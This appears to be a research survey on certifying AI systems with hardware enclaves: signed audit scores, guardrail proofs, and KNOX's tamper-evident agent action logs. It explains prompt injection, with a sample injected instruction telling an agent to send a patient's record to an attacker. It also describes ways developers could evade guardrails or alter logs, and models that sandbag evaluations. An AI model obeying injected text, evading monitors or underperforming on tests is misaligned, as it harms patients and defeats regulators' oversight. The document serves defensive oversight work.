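An enclave's signature can show that F ran, but a hospital would also need an auditor's signature to show that F works. McCann's purity certificates combine signatures in this way, although the audited property is much narrower than medical safety. The certificates concern executors, the small programs that carry out single steps in an AI workflow. An executor is supposed to return a description of an action, such as sending a web request, to a central program that checks permissions before acting. McCann calls an executor "pure" if it cannot act by itself.

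To make this checkable, the developer compiles the executor to WebAssembly, a format in which a program can call only the outside functions that it lists as imports. The certifier compares the list with a whitelist of harmless functions and signs

σ = Sign(k, H(program) ‖ H(proof))

where k is the certifier's private key and the proof is the list of imports with a classification for each. Before running the executor, a gate performs six checks. It verifies the signature and both hashes, reads the imports from the program again, compares them with the current whitelist, and confirms that the proof's conclusion is "pure". The certificate takes up 1,347 bytes, and McCann measured about 50 microseconds for checking it on full-sized executors.

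The environment that ran the executor then adds its own signature over hashes of the certificate, the proof and a description of the environment. An outside verifier checks both signatures. In McCann's design, the verifier has the environment's public key on a list of trusted keys, and nothing ties that key to an enclave. Whoever holds the private key can therefore claim that the gate ran when it didn't. McCann treats enclaves as a complementary technology. The environment could combine the two by generating its key pair inside an enclave and putting the public key in an attestation quote.

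A medical auditor who copied McCann's scheme should also sign the date and whitelist version stored beside the two hashes. By McCann's definition, the certifier's signature covers the hashes but not those fields, so someone could alter them without invalidating the signature. McCann's gate can check purity itself by reading the imports, but no gate can check in microseconds that F catches dangerous doses, so the verifier in the medical case has to rely on the auditor. McCann also notes that even a pure executor could leak confidential data by hiding it in the address of a web request it asks for.

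A hospital may also want to know who authorised an AI agent's action. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, starts from an action evidence package, a signed record of what an agent did, who or what authorised it, and how it turned out. The agent's own software writes this record, so its signature doesn't show that the record is true. Sokolov proposes hashing the outcome with a fresh nonce and including the hash in a hardware quote, which also contains a measurement of the model.

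The verifier uses the record to classify the action as authorised, unauthorised or indeterminate. It uses the quote to classify the platform as "attested", "contested" (a measurement is wrong) or "expired" (the evidence is out of date). Sokolov is most interested in authorised actions on contested platforms, where the record appears to be in order but the hardware evidence contradicts it.

In a small experiment by Sokolov, the verifier labelled an intact platform as attested, a changed model measurement as contested, and an old quote as expired. It also rejected a forged outcome presented with a genuine quote. But the experiment used a software emulator of a TPM, a simplified verifier, an invented action record and a stand-in for the model's hash. It shows that the parts fit together, but Sokolov says it gives no hardware guarantee. The hash also covers only the outcome, so the record's own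 signature has to protect the rest, including the name of whoever approved the action.

### Adding an agent's tools to the certificate

An ordinary certificate for an agent stays valid when the agent gains new abilities. In the preprint *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, Zhou (2026) gives the example of an agent certified to write code and run tests that later gets a web browser from a plugin marketplace. Its name and key are unchanged, so other systems still trust it. Zhou proposes a capability-bound certificate that becomes unusable when the agent's tools change.

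The certificate extends X.509. Besides the usual identity, public key, dates and signature, it names the agent's model, limits on the agent's authority, and how reproducible its outputs should be. It also contains a hash of the full tool list, with each tool's name, version, code hash and permissions. When the agent requests access to something, the verifier makes four checks:

1. Every signature in the chain is valid, and no agent has passed on more authority than it has.
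2. The hash of the agent's current tool list equals the hash in the certificate.
3. The request is within the certificate's limits.
4. Nobody has revoked the certificate.

Verification takes about 97 microseconds, according to Zhou. A version that lets an agent prove facts about its certificate without revealing its whole tool list takes 13.8 milliseconds, which might be worth the extra time between competing companies.

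Zhou argues that enclaves don't make these certificates unnecessary, because an attested agent can still acquire tools silently. This is true when tools arrive after launch and the measured code neither blocks nor records them. Equally important, the certificates depend on enclaves. In check 2, software has to report the agent's current tools, and dishonest software could keep reporting the old list. An enclave running approved code could compute the hash and sign it with sk, so the two methods work better together.

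Closed-source tools are a weak point. Since outsiders can't hash their code, Zhou's certificate hashes only their public descriptions (name, version and interface). The supplier of a drug-interaction tool could change how the tool works without changing its description, and the agent's certificate would remain valid.

### Expiry, new keys and new software

A statement that F checked a particular answer on 3 March will still be true in ten years. But someone who steals sk in May could sign a new certificate and date it 3 March. Certificates for keys should therefore be short-lived, and the verifier needs evidence of the date that doesn't depend on sk. An auditor's statement that F works also needs an expiry date, because new drugs come onto the market and an old test won't cover them.

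DigiCert's demonstration certificate lasts 90 days, while the last certificate in AWS's chain, which covers the key that signs an enclave's quote, lasts about three hours. For ordinary websites, SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the CA/Browser Forum, the industry body that sets the rules, voted to cut the maximum to 47 days. A short lifetime limits the damage from a stolen key even if nobody notices the theft and revokes the certificate. But the enclave must repeat attestation more often, and an outage at the attestation service could then interrupt patient care.

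Key rotation, the regular replacement of keys, is simple if the enclave generates a new key pair and obtains a new quote each time it starts. The verifier shouldn't accept a new public key just because the old private key signed it, since anyone who stole the old key could sign a key of their own. To check old certificates, a hospital has to keep the old public key, its quote, the chip maker's certificates and the reference value that applied at the time.

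Software updates are more awkward, because any change to the measured code changes m. If the developer fixes a security hole in F, verifiers will reject the new version until the regulator publishes its measurement. The regulator can approve releases in advance and accept both versions during the changeover. It must then withdraw the old measurement, or the developer could go back to the insecure version. Verifiers could avoid the delay by accepting any code the developer has signed, but the developer would then be approving its own code.

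Updating an enclave also causes a problem for sealed data. Under SGX's stricter sealing policy, the updated enclave can't open data sealed by the old one, and under the looser policy, any enclave from the same developer on that machine can. For sk, it is probably best to let the old key disappear and generate a new one. For records that have to survive, the old enclave could check the new one's quote against the regulator's list before transferring them.

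### Rollback, cloning and public logs

Suppose the regulator wants a running total of the answers that F has blocked, and the enclave stores the total on disk in sealed form. The developer can't read or edit the sealed file, but it controls the disk and can put back last week's copy, which is equally genuine. The enclave then resumes with the lower total. This is a rollback attack. *Rollbaccine* (2025), a study of storage for enclaves, explains that if the attack happens while the enclave is off, the restarted program can't tell it from an ordinary crash. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) notes that an outdated sealed state may also reactivate vulnerabilities that a patch had removed.

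The standard defence against rollback is a monotonic counter, which can only increase. The enclave stores the counter's value with its data and rejects any file with an older value. But *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) observes that commercial enclaves rarely provide such counters. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) reports that SGX in the cloud has no hardware counters. Large services have built their own defences. According to *Rollbaccine*, Signal's key recovery system uses a modified protocol for keeping several machines in agreement, and Microsoft's enclave-based ledger uses a Merkle tree.

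Counters don't necessarily stop cloning, in which the operator runs two copies of the same enclave. On SGX, copies on one machine share sealing keys, so one copy can open a secret that another has sealed to disk. If F's enclave seals sk, the developer could run two copies that both sign as the same enclave. Each could issue its own certificate number 501 and keep its own total of blocked answers, and the developer could show the regulator whichever total it preferred.

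Briongos and colleagues examined 72 SGX applications and found 14 vulnerable to cloning, including three that used monotonic counters against rollback. Databases had the highest rate, with nine of the 14 databases vulnerable, typically because the operator could show two users different versions of the same data. Few of the 72 applications involve AI, so the proportion may not apply to certificate systems, but a service that keeps totals or serial numbers has the same weakness.

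If each enclave generates its own key and never stores it, clones at least have different public keys. A regulator that registers one key for the service would then reject certificates from any other copy. Briongos and colleagues also built CloneBuster, which an enclave uses to look for signs of a copy competing for the processor's cache. It was highly accurate in their tests, but it can't find a copy on another machine.

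A transparency log, a public list that anyone can add to but nobody can quietly delete from, helps with several of these problems. If verifiers accept only keys in the log, the regulator can count the enclaves issuing certificates. If the enclave also logs the Merkle root of each day's certificates, the entry proves that they existed by that date, so a thief can't later insert one dated 3 March. Two different roots for the same key and day would reveal a clone, and a fall in a logged total would reveal a rollback. The log's operator could in principle show different lists to different people, so the regulator and hospitals should compare the lists they see.

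Logs can also record approved software. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), by the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM, argues that a software hash is meaningful only when tied to something like an audit. If the developer must publish every build of F, it can't secretly deploy a malicious one and deny it afterwards. But the group acknowledges that a log doesn't guarantee anyone has inspected the software. A harmful build could stay in the public log for months while hospitals continue to accept its certificates.

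## Can enclaves certify the result of a model evaluation?

Before an auditor can sign a statement that the medical service is safe enough, somebody has to test it. The developer won't hand over the model's weights, because anyone with a copy could run or sell it. The auditor won't hand over the test questions, because the developer could train the model on them, and the score would then mean little. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, one side has always had to take the risk of sending its model or its questions to the other. The public sees neither the model nor the questions and has to trust the published score.

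Evaluators have mostly relied on companies' promises. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) mentions contracts and "zero-logging" protocols, under which a company doesn't record an evaluator's prompts. An evaluator can't check from outside whether the company complies. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) describes a better arrangement, in which an auditor learns only the results of targeted tests but can still verify that the tests ran correctly.

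### Running a secret test on a secret model

An enclave can do this by taking both secrets as encrypted inputs. *Attestable Audits*, the design from the University of Cambridge, works as follows.

1. The enclave starts from a public program, whose measurement anyone can compute, and generates a key pair.
2. It publishes a quote that contains the public key.
3. The developer checks the quote and encrypts the weights so that only this enclave can decrypt them.
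4. The auditor checks the quote and encrypts the test code and questions in the same way.
5. The enclave decrypts everything, hashes it, and runs the test code against the model in a sandbox, which stops either of them from interfering with the rest of the enclave.
6. The enclave outputs one overall result and publishes a quote for it in a transparency log.

Leaving out the firmware version and nonce, the final quote is

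σ = Sign(ak, m ‖ H(W) ‖ H(C) ‖ H(D) ‖ R)

where W is the weights, C the test code, D the questions and R the result. As before, ak is the attestation key and m is the measurement of the enclave's program.

Outsiders can't tell from H(D) what the questions were, but the hash stops the auditor from later claiming to have used a different test. When the auditor retires the questions and publishes them, anyone can recompute the hash to check that they are the ones used, then read them to see whether the test was a serious one.

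Step 5 is risky for the developer because code it may never have read runs next to its weights. The developer is protected because only R leaves the enclave. A malicious auditor could hide a few bits of information in the digits of a score, but not the billions of numbers that make up a model. The developer should therefore study the public program closely to make sure it lets nothing else out.

### Results from the Cambridge prototype

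*Attestable Audits* involves four parties: the developer, the auditor, the user, and a regulator who agrees on the test code and questions with the auditor. The prototype runs on AWS Nitro enclaves, so all four must trust AWS. It has no GPU and uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small open model from Meta, with its weights rounded to 4 bits to fit in memory.

The researchers ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. A summarization task scores how closely the model's summaries resemble reference summaries. ToxicChat tests whether the model produces toxic answers. They repeated the tests without an enclave, on ordinary processors and on a GPU.

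| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | No enclave, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of weights | 4-bit | 4-bit | 4-bit | 16-bit |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Summary similarity | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |

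The enclave seems to have had little effect on the scores. With 500 questions, chance typically moves the accuracy by about two percentage points, so the first three MMLU results are consistent with each other. The GPU version did better because its weights were more precise and it could process longer texts.

The enclave itself reduced speed by only about a tenth, while the lack of a GPU reduced it much more. At these rates, producing 100,000 tokens takes about 15 hours in the enclave and eight minutes on the GPU. The paper gives the enclave's cost as 21.7 times that of the GPU, but the prices in its table imply about 48 times, and the 21.7 figure matches the four-core run without an enclave. The paper estimates that enclaves with GPUs could reduce the overhead to a factor of about five.

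A hospital also wants to know that the model answering its questions is the one that was audited. In this design, the developer serves the model from another enclave, which downloads the audit's quote from the log and includes it in its own first quote. When the developer loads the weights, the enclave hashes them and stops if the hash differs from the audited one. Each answer comes with a fresh quote that links the weights, the question, the answer and the audit result. The hospital checks this quote against the log.

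The link is weaker if the developer serves a more precise version of the model than the auditor tested. Since Nitro enclaves can't hold large models, the design lets an enclave round the full model's weights and certify that the smaller version came from it. The developer can then serve the full model and present the audit of the smaller one as a valid approximation. But a quote can prove that one set of weights is a rounded copy of the other, not that the two behave alike, so a regulator who cares about rare dangerous answers should probably insist on testing the version that patients will use.

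*Attestable Audits* also suggests repeating the audit on enclaves from several vendors, so that each verifier can choose which quote to believe. This makes a score harder to fake, but it puts the model weights and the audit questions at greater risk, because breaking any one of the enclaves would expose both.

### Property cards and the cost of hashing

Many developers publish test results in a model card, a short document about what a model is for and how well it performs, but readers have to trust the developer, who writes the card. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, offers to compute and sign some results itself, but the developer must hand over the model, and Hugging Face can certify only what it can compute. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) proposes having an SGX enclave compute the result and sign it together with hashes of the model and data. The output, called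 a verifiable property card, can describe a data set, a model or a single answer.

Laminator has two roots of trust, the chip maker and a certifier for facts that the enclave can't establish, such as where a data set came from. The enclave might certify that the medical model scored 94% on the data set with hash d, but unless someone the regulator trusts has certified that d is the hash of the approved test, the developer could have written 100 easy questions of its own. Duddu and colleagues describe Laminator's overhead as negligible for work that already runs in an enclave. However, Laminator covers classifiers on ordinary processors, while language models need GPUs and use data sets too large for an SGX enclave.

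Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, extend the method to language models, using Intel TDX and an Nvidia H100 GPU. Their main problem was large data sets, which stay on a disk that the host controls. If the enclave hashed the data in advance, the host could swap some records before the model read them. The enclave therefore hashes each record as it reads it. Training also reads records in random order, which would change an ordinary running hash, so the system multiplies the hashes together:

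H(D) = h(d₁ ‖ 1) × h(d₂ ‖ 2) × … × h(dₙ ‖ n)

Here dᵢ is record number i, and the arithmetic is modulo a 2,048-bit prime. The product does not depend on the order of the factors. Including the record's number lets a verifier detect when a host supplies one record in place of another.

For an evaluation, the quote covers hashes of the weights, the tokenizer (which splits text into units for the model), the questions and the score, along with the GPU's own attestation. The table shows the times for Llama-3.1-8B. The baseline already runs in TDX, so the increase in time comes only from hashing, attestation and the delays they cause.

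| Task | Baseline | With certificate | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, questions held in memory | 7.73 min | 7.93 min | 2.6% |
| MMLU, questions read from disk | 7.80 min | 8.78 min | 12.6% |
| Translation test, questions held in memory | 121.23 min | 121.71 min | 0.4% |
| Session of 50 questions | 227.0 s | 256.2 s | 12.8% |
| One question | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 198% |

Chantasantitam and colleagues report somewhat lower percentages because they divide the extra time by the total time instead of the baseline. In the single-question test, hashing took 27 of the 29 extra seconds, mostly for the 15-gigabyte model. An evaluation with thousands of questions needs to hash the model only once, so the extra time is not a serious objection to certifying a score in this way.

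PAL\*M lets a verifier check a result without seeing the developer's model or data, but the developer could read an auditor's questions because its host saves the inputs to disk before the enclave reads them. To keep the questions secret, an auditor would have to add the encryption step from the Cambridge design. Chantasantitam and colleagues also used a formal verification tool to check that nobody can forge results under their assumptions. Their assumptions include that nobody attacks the hardware physically, which is doubtful if the developer runs the evaluation on its own server.

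### Audits with more than two parties

A medical audit might use the developer's weights, an auditor's test code, a hospital's patient records and a regulator's pass mark. Each party would want to hide its contribution from some of the others. Existing projects build a custom protocol for each kind of audit, so every new combination of parties and secrets requires establishing the chain of trust again. *Cove*, a framework presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, addresses this problem.

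*Cove* instead combines attested computations into reusable workflows. Chantasantitam and colleagues describe chains that follow the same logic. If one quote shows that fine-tuning produced a model with hash h, and another shows that the model with hash h gave a particular answer, a verifier can join them without a new protocol. In the medical audit, a hospital's enclave could remove names from the patient records and certify the hash of the cleaned set. The test enclave would then accept only data with that hash.

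*Cove* applies its components to confidential benchmarks, to answers from a model with attested capabilities, and to "bilateral capability verification", which could be useful to two developers or states that distrust each other. An open-source version runs on Intel TDX through Phala Cloud, a commercial hosting service. The demonstration covers only a confidential benchmark, as does the Cambridge prototype, so the claimed advantage in more complicated audits is still largely undemonstrated.

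Joining computations correctly also requires rules about where data may go. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) criticises Cocos AI, another platform for joint work in enclaves, because its attestation can list the participants, programs and data sets, but the list doesn't govern how data moves between them. Programs that share the enclave could collude or smuggle data out. The criticism comes from a competing design, but it applies to any audit in which several parties supply code. The hospital needs to know that the test code can read its records and that nothing can copy them into the developer's output.

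### Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced what it calls the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller ones. Singapore's AI Safety Institute evaluated it with its own unreleased prompts, and AVERI evaluated it with prompts from MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* describes AVERI as a new institute for AI audits formed by Miles Brundage, a former policy chief at OpenAI. Each party used PySyft, software supplied by the nonprofit OpenMined, to submit its confidential material and approve what would run.

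The evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the model's responses. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), the technical paper on the pilot, explains that AVERI's prompts came from a reserve set that no model had ever processed. The prompts covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and hate speech.

This protection relied on hardware enclaves, not encryption alone. Isaac and colleagues write of a cryptographic "box", but their diagram shows a "GPU Enclave", and they name Google Cloud's Confidential Space as the technology. *Double Blind Evals* specifies an Nvidia H100 in confidential mode and Nvidia's attestation software. Google streamed the weights into the enclave when the enclave started.

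The main finding was that the arrangement works with assets the parties want to protect. OpenMined says Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute tried a similar evaluation in 2024, but only with public material, including GPT-2, a model from 2019. DeepMind's announcement gives no scores, so it offers no evidence on whether hiding the prompts changed the result.

The evaluators still had to trust Google, which made the model, ran the cloud and wrote part of the software inside the enclave. A quote can identify that software, but somebody has to examine the software to learn whether it could leak a prompt. A member of the public would also have to trust AVERI, which decrypted the model's outputs and had its staff judge them. A signature from the enclave could show which outputs the model produced, but AVERI decided whether an output was harmful. In the Cambridge prototype, by contrast,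 the enclave computes the score. Human judgement may well be better for subtle medical advice, but a certificate for the final score would then need the auditor's signature as well as the enclave's.

### From a certified score to compliance

*Attestable Audits* lets users verify that a model with a certain hash got a certain score. This is less than the paper promises, which is that users can verify they are dealing with a "compliant AI model". In the prototype, the model gave toxic answers in 2.4% of test cases. No hardware can determine whether that rate is acceptable, or whether the test cases resemble what real users ask.

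Suppose the medical regulator forbids the service to recommend dangerous doses, and benchmark B asks about common drugs in healthy adults. The model could score 99% on B and still give dangerous advice about children or patients with kidney disease, and the enclave would correctly certify the score. Contamination creates a similar problem. If B's questions were in the developer's training data, the quote would still be accurate, because it records only that the model answered 99% of them correctly.

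Enclaves can reduce both problems. Keeping the questions encrypted prevents a leak during the evaluation, though it can't show that nobody leaked them earlier. A developer could also use an enclave to search the training data for the test questions and certify that there was no match, provided that another certificate showed that the search covered all the training data. Enclaves may make better tests possible too. *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a platform that now tests medical models on real clinical data without exposing the patients' data or the model's code. Hospitals that wouldn't otherwise share patient records may agree to such a test, and a regulator could learn more from it than from invented questions.

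Even with a good test, a developer who can take it repeatedly may pass by luck. Suppose filter F must catch at least 95% of 500 dangerous answers, but catches only 93% in general. It has about a 4% chance of passing. If the developer prepares 20 slightly different versions that miss different answers, the chance that at least one passes is more than half. The developer can then publish that version's certificate, which is genuine, without disclosing the other 19 versions. Keeping the questions secret helps because the auditor has to supply them for every run and can refuse to do so 20 times. If the developer holds the test set, the regulator would need a log of every attempt, including the failures.

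A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. *Attestable Audits* cites research on models that deliberately underperform in evaluations, which could make a dangerous model look harmless. An enclave hides the questions from the developer, but the model has to read them, and the hardware does not prevent the model from recognising a test.

The regulator's rule applies to the whole service, so the test certificate, like a certificate for a single answer, should cover the standing instructions, the filter and any tools as well as the weights. The regulator still needs separate certificates for what the system does once it is in use.

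A certified score can be useful even when it is misleading. In the Cambridge design, each answer comes with a quote that identifies the model and its audit result. A doctor who receives a dangerous recommendation can give the regulator proof that a model with a passing score produced it, and the developer can't claim it came from another version. The regulator would know that the test had missed a problem and could add the case to the next test.

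## Can enclaves certify what a deployed AI agent did?

A certified test score describes a model on the day of the test. Once the medical service is treating patients, the regulator also needs evidence of what the service does, especially once it works as an agent that opens records and sends email.

The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes an early attempt to enforce a policy on a deployed model. The institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, and the startup Mithril Security built a demonstration in which a "custodian" leases a model to a "borrower", who runs it on their own servers. The model runs in an Intel SGX enclave, which hides the weights from the borrower, reports how much computing the borrower uses and contains an off-switch that the borrower can't remove. The institute imagines the United States leasing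 models to allied countries in this way.

The demonstration ran on ordinary processors, and the institute says it is too slow and too vulnerable to certain hardware attacks to deploy as it stands. The policy is also crude, because a report on the amount of computing would look the same whether the borrower was translating leaflets or planning a cyberattack. Two systems from 2026 certify more. Proof-of-Guardrail certifies that a safety check ran on an answer, and KNOX certifies a record of an agent's actions.

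### Proving that a guardrail ran

Jin and colleagues designed Proof-of-Guardrail for agents that strangers offer as online services, such as bots on the messaging platform Telegram. The guardrail is public, but the developer keeps the agent private because its instructions are valuable.

1. The developer puts the guardrail in a public wrapper program and launches it in an AWS Nitro enclave, which measures it.
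2. The wrapper then loads the private agent, which the measurement doesn't cover.
3. The agent can reach a language model only through a proxy inside the enclave. The proxy applies the guardrail to inputs, tool calls and outputs.
4. For each question x and response r, the wrapper obtains a quote containing H(x, r), which the user checks as described earlier.

Unlike the audits in the Cambridge design, this doesn't need repeating when the developer changes the agent, as long as the guardrail stays the same. As a result, the developer can deploy an agent that nobody has tested with the guardrail.

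Jin and colleagues tried the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use many tools, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as the underlying model. The 210 tampering tests mentioned earlier break down as follows:

| Change | Trials | Detected | Check that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line of the guardrail's code | 10 | 10 | Measurement |
| One random byte of the quote | 100 | 100 | Signature |
| The response | 100 | 100 | Hash of question and response |

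Jin and colleagues compared the system's speed with that of the same agent on an ordinary server. They used two guardrails: Llama Guard 3, which looks for unsafe content, and Loki, which extracts factual claims from an answer and checks them by searching the web.

| Step | In the enclave | Ordinary server | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.55 s | 0.42 s | 29.7% |
| Writing the response (safety questions) | 2.83 s | 2.05 s | 38.0% |
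| Loki fact check | 20.4 s | 16.0 s | 27.8% |
| Writing the response (factual questions) | 2.41 s | 1.93 s | 24.8% |
| Producing the quote | 97.8 ms | | |
| Checking the quote | 5.1 ms | | |

The paper's average overhead of 34% is for the two safety rows only. The average across all four rows is 30%. The extra time comes from encryption and from the proxies that connect the enclave to the network. A person chatting with a bot would hardly notice it. A Loki user would notice the 20-second wait, but most of that is the fact check itself.

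The server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small server that could run the agent without an enclave. Over a full month, that is about $138 instead of $7.50. Nitro needs a larger machine because the guardrail's whole software environment, including a Linux kernel, has to fit in the enclave's memory. A developer who already rents a large server would pay much less extra.

In these trials, neither GPT-5.1 nor Llama Guard 3 ran inside the enclave. The wrapper sent text to outside services and used their responses. Its public code shows which services it calls, and the wrapper could check their certificates to confirm that it has reached the real ones. But the quote can't show that the service ran Llama Guard 3 and not a cheaper substitute. Jin and colleagues leave it to the verifier to decide whether to trust these services. If the medical developer called filter F in this way,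 the regulator would have to trust the company hosting F instead of the developer, with no more evidence than before. The regulator should therefore insist that F itself run in an enclave.

### Proof of execution is not proof of safety

Even a guardrail that certainly ran may not have worked. On unsafe content, Llama Guard 3 had an F1 score of 0.56 in Jin and colleagues' examples. The F1 score combines precision P, the share of flagged cases that really are unsafe, with recall R, the share of unsafe cases that get flagged:

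F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = (2 × 0.59 × 0.54) / (0.59 + 0.54) ≈ 0.56

The guardrail's recall is the 54% mentioned earlier, and its precision means that for every 54 unsafe answers it caught, it would also flag about 38 harmless ones. Loki did better at finding false claims, with an F1 of 0.76, but missed about a fifth of them.

These figures measure a guardrail's performance on ordinary examples. A malicious developer can learn to get around a public guardrail, such as by running a private copy and rewriting a misleading answer until it passes. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that gets false advice past its guardrail and shows users a genuine proof. The medical developer could look for ways to recommend its own drugs that F doesn't recognise as a problem. F's average accuracy would then be a poor guide to the service's behaviour, because the developer would be choosing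 the cases in which F fails.

Jin and colleagues recommend that users demand proofs only for guardrails that the research community regards as best practice. This would help against weak guardrails but less against a developer who has studied a good one. Keeping part of F secret, as the Cambridge design does with test questions, would make it harder for the developer to practise evading F in private. The developer could still learn a lot about F by sending questions to its own service and seeing which answers F blocks.

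The Telegram demonstration has further weaknesses. A user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a newly launched crypto token, and the agent advises against it and offers an attestation. The hash omits the user's question, which creates the risk described earlier. The agent's message includes the line "tee_verified: true", which any bot could write without an enclave, so users have to request the full quote and check it themselves. A hospital's software could do this every time, but most people on Telegram probably won't. Since the quote comes only on request, a dishonest developer could answer most users from an ordinary server and use the enclave only for those who ask.

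### Article 57 as a specification

A guardrail on an agent's answers is of limited use when the agent can do harm before it answers, for instance by emailing a patient's record to a stranger. KNOX, by Duddu and colleagues, is meant to show regulators everything an agent did during a trial. Its requirements come from the European Union's AI Act, particularly Article 57 on regulatory sandboxes. These let companies test AI systems in a controlled environment, under an authority's supervision, before selling them.

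*AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026) explains that the Act obliges the EU's member states to set up or join at least one sandbox. Companies can choose whether to apply, so Duddu and colleagues overstate the law when they begin by saying that regulations require companies to run their models in such a sandbox. *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* (Pala, 2026) reports that the states' deadline has been extended to August 2027.

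The Act doesn't describe the technology of a sandbox, so Duddu and colleagues derive four requirements from it:

| Requirement | Basis in the law | KNOX's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Sandboxes should help companies comply with the law and include safeguards | A monitor checks every action before it happens |
| Confidentiality | Article 78 protects trade secrets and source code | The models run in enclaves, and regulators receive only a record |
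| Attestability | The authority must document what happened and cooperate with authorities in other states | Any number of regulators can check the same signed record |
| Scalability | Regulators treat connected AI agents as one system | The record can cover several tasks and several agents |

The third row involves the most interpretation. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, the authority writes an exit report and, if the company asks, a written proof of what the company successfully did in the sandbox. Other regulators must take these documents "positively into account" when they assess the product. The article doesn't call for a signature from a chip. KNOX's record could help an authority write an accurate report, but it couldn't replace it.

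The report may not establish that a system is legal. CADE's *The European Commission launches consultation on draft rules for AI regulatory sandboxes* says that under the draft rules, the written proof and exit report were evidence of participation and learning, not a declaration of conformity with the Act. Implementing Regulation 2026/2487 has since set binding common rules, according to newmoney's *ΕΕ*, a Greek news report.

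### Plan first, then check every action

KNOX is mainly a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read. Suppose a doctor asks the medical agent to check a patient's drugs for interactions and email her the answer. The agent looks up a drug on a web page, where the attacker has written "send this patient's record to the following address". A language model may treat this instruction as part of its task.

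Duddu and colleagues therefore divide the work between two models. A planner reads the doctor's request before any outside text and writes down what should happen. An executor then does the work and reads the web page. Both run in an Intel TDX confidential virtual machine with an Nvidia H100 GPU. The planner's output is the policy manifest:

(p, C, R, stop) → (T, Γ)

Here p is the doctor's request, C lists what each available tool needs from the operating system, R is the applicable regulations, and "stop" is a condition such as a time limit. T is the expected sequence of tool calls, and Γ is a set of four guards. The enclave signs the manifest together with its inputs, so nobody can later substitute a more permissive plan.

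Every action then has to pass through a reference monitor, ordinary software that applies the guards:

| Guard | What the monitor checks | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | The action is the next one in the plan, with the same tool and parameters | Exact comparison of hashes |
| System call | The tool asks the operating system only for things the plan requires | Exact comparison with a list, backed by filters in the operating system |
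| Stop | No time limit, resource limit or stop signal applies | Exact test |
| Regulation | A disclosure of personal data is legal under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, or HIPAA, the US health privacy law | A language model's judgement |

For the regulation guard, the monitor reduces each action to five facts: the sender, the recipient, the person the data is about, the type of data and the terms of the transfer. In the paper's example, a hospital's agent sends a patient's lab results to an insurer for payment. If only the recipient changes, from the insurer to a marketing company, a different rule applies and the outcome changes.

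If the executor follows the attacker's instruction, the email doesn't match the next step in T, and the monitor blocks it. The monitor also blocks harmless changes of plan, so an agent that discovered an allergy halfway through, for example, couldn't look up another drug. Duddu and colleagues accept this because a sandbox is for testing. They suggest a regulator could refuse deployment if the monitor blocks too large a share of an agent's actions. In a working hospital, the same strictness would probably make the agent hard to use.

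### A chain of three actions

The monitor records every action, including those it blocks. Each entry i has a hash mᵢ of its contents, and the entries form a chain:

cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁ ‖ i ‖ mᵢ), with c₀ = H(∅)

where ∅ is an empty input and i is the entry's number. Each value depends on all the entries before it, so the last one, called the head, stands for the whole record.

Suppose the medical agent reads the patient's drug list and tries to email it to the attacker. The monitor blocks the email, and the agent then emails the doctor. KNOX makes several entries for each action, but this example uses one. Real hashes are long, so the last column uses a toy version, the last three digits of 31c + 7i + m. It starts from c₀ = 1 and takes 412, 155 and 908 as the hashes of the three entries.

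| Entry | Formula | Toy value |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the drug list (allowed) | c₁ = H(c₀ ‖ 1 ‖ m₁) | 450 |
| 2. Email the list to the attacker (blocked) | c₂ = H(c₁ ‖ 2 ‖ m₂) | 119 |
| 3. Email the doctor (allowed) | c₃ = H(c₂ ‖ 3 ‖ m₃) | 618 |

The developer wants to delete entry 2 because it raises the share of blocked actions. Deleting it makes entry 3 follow directly from c₁. If entry 3 keeps its number, the head becomes H(c₁ ‖ 3 ‖ m₃), or 879 in the toy version, and the numbering has a gap. If the developer renumbers it as 2, the head becomes H(c₁ ‖ 2 ‖ m₃), or 872. Neither matches the correct head, 618. With the toy hash, the developer could easily adjust entry 3 until the head was 618, but nobody knows a practical way to do that with a real hash.

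The chain alone doesn't prove where the record came from, since anyone can invent three actions and compute a consistent head. KNOX therefore puts the head into a quote at the end of the run. The quote also covers a second hash, the structure root s, which records how the entries are connected. When several agents work in parallel, s shows which agent did which task and that none is missing. This single quote covers the entire record of the run and the enclave key that signs the entries.

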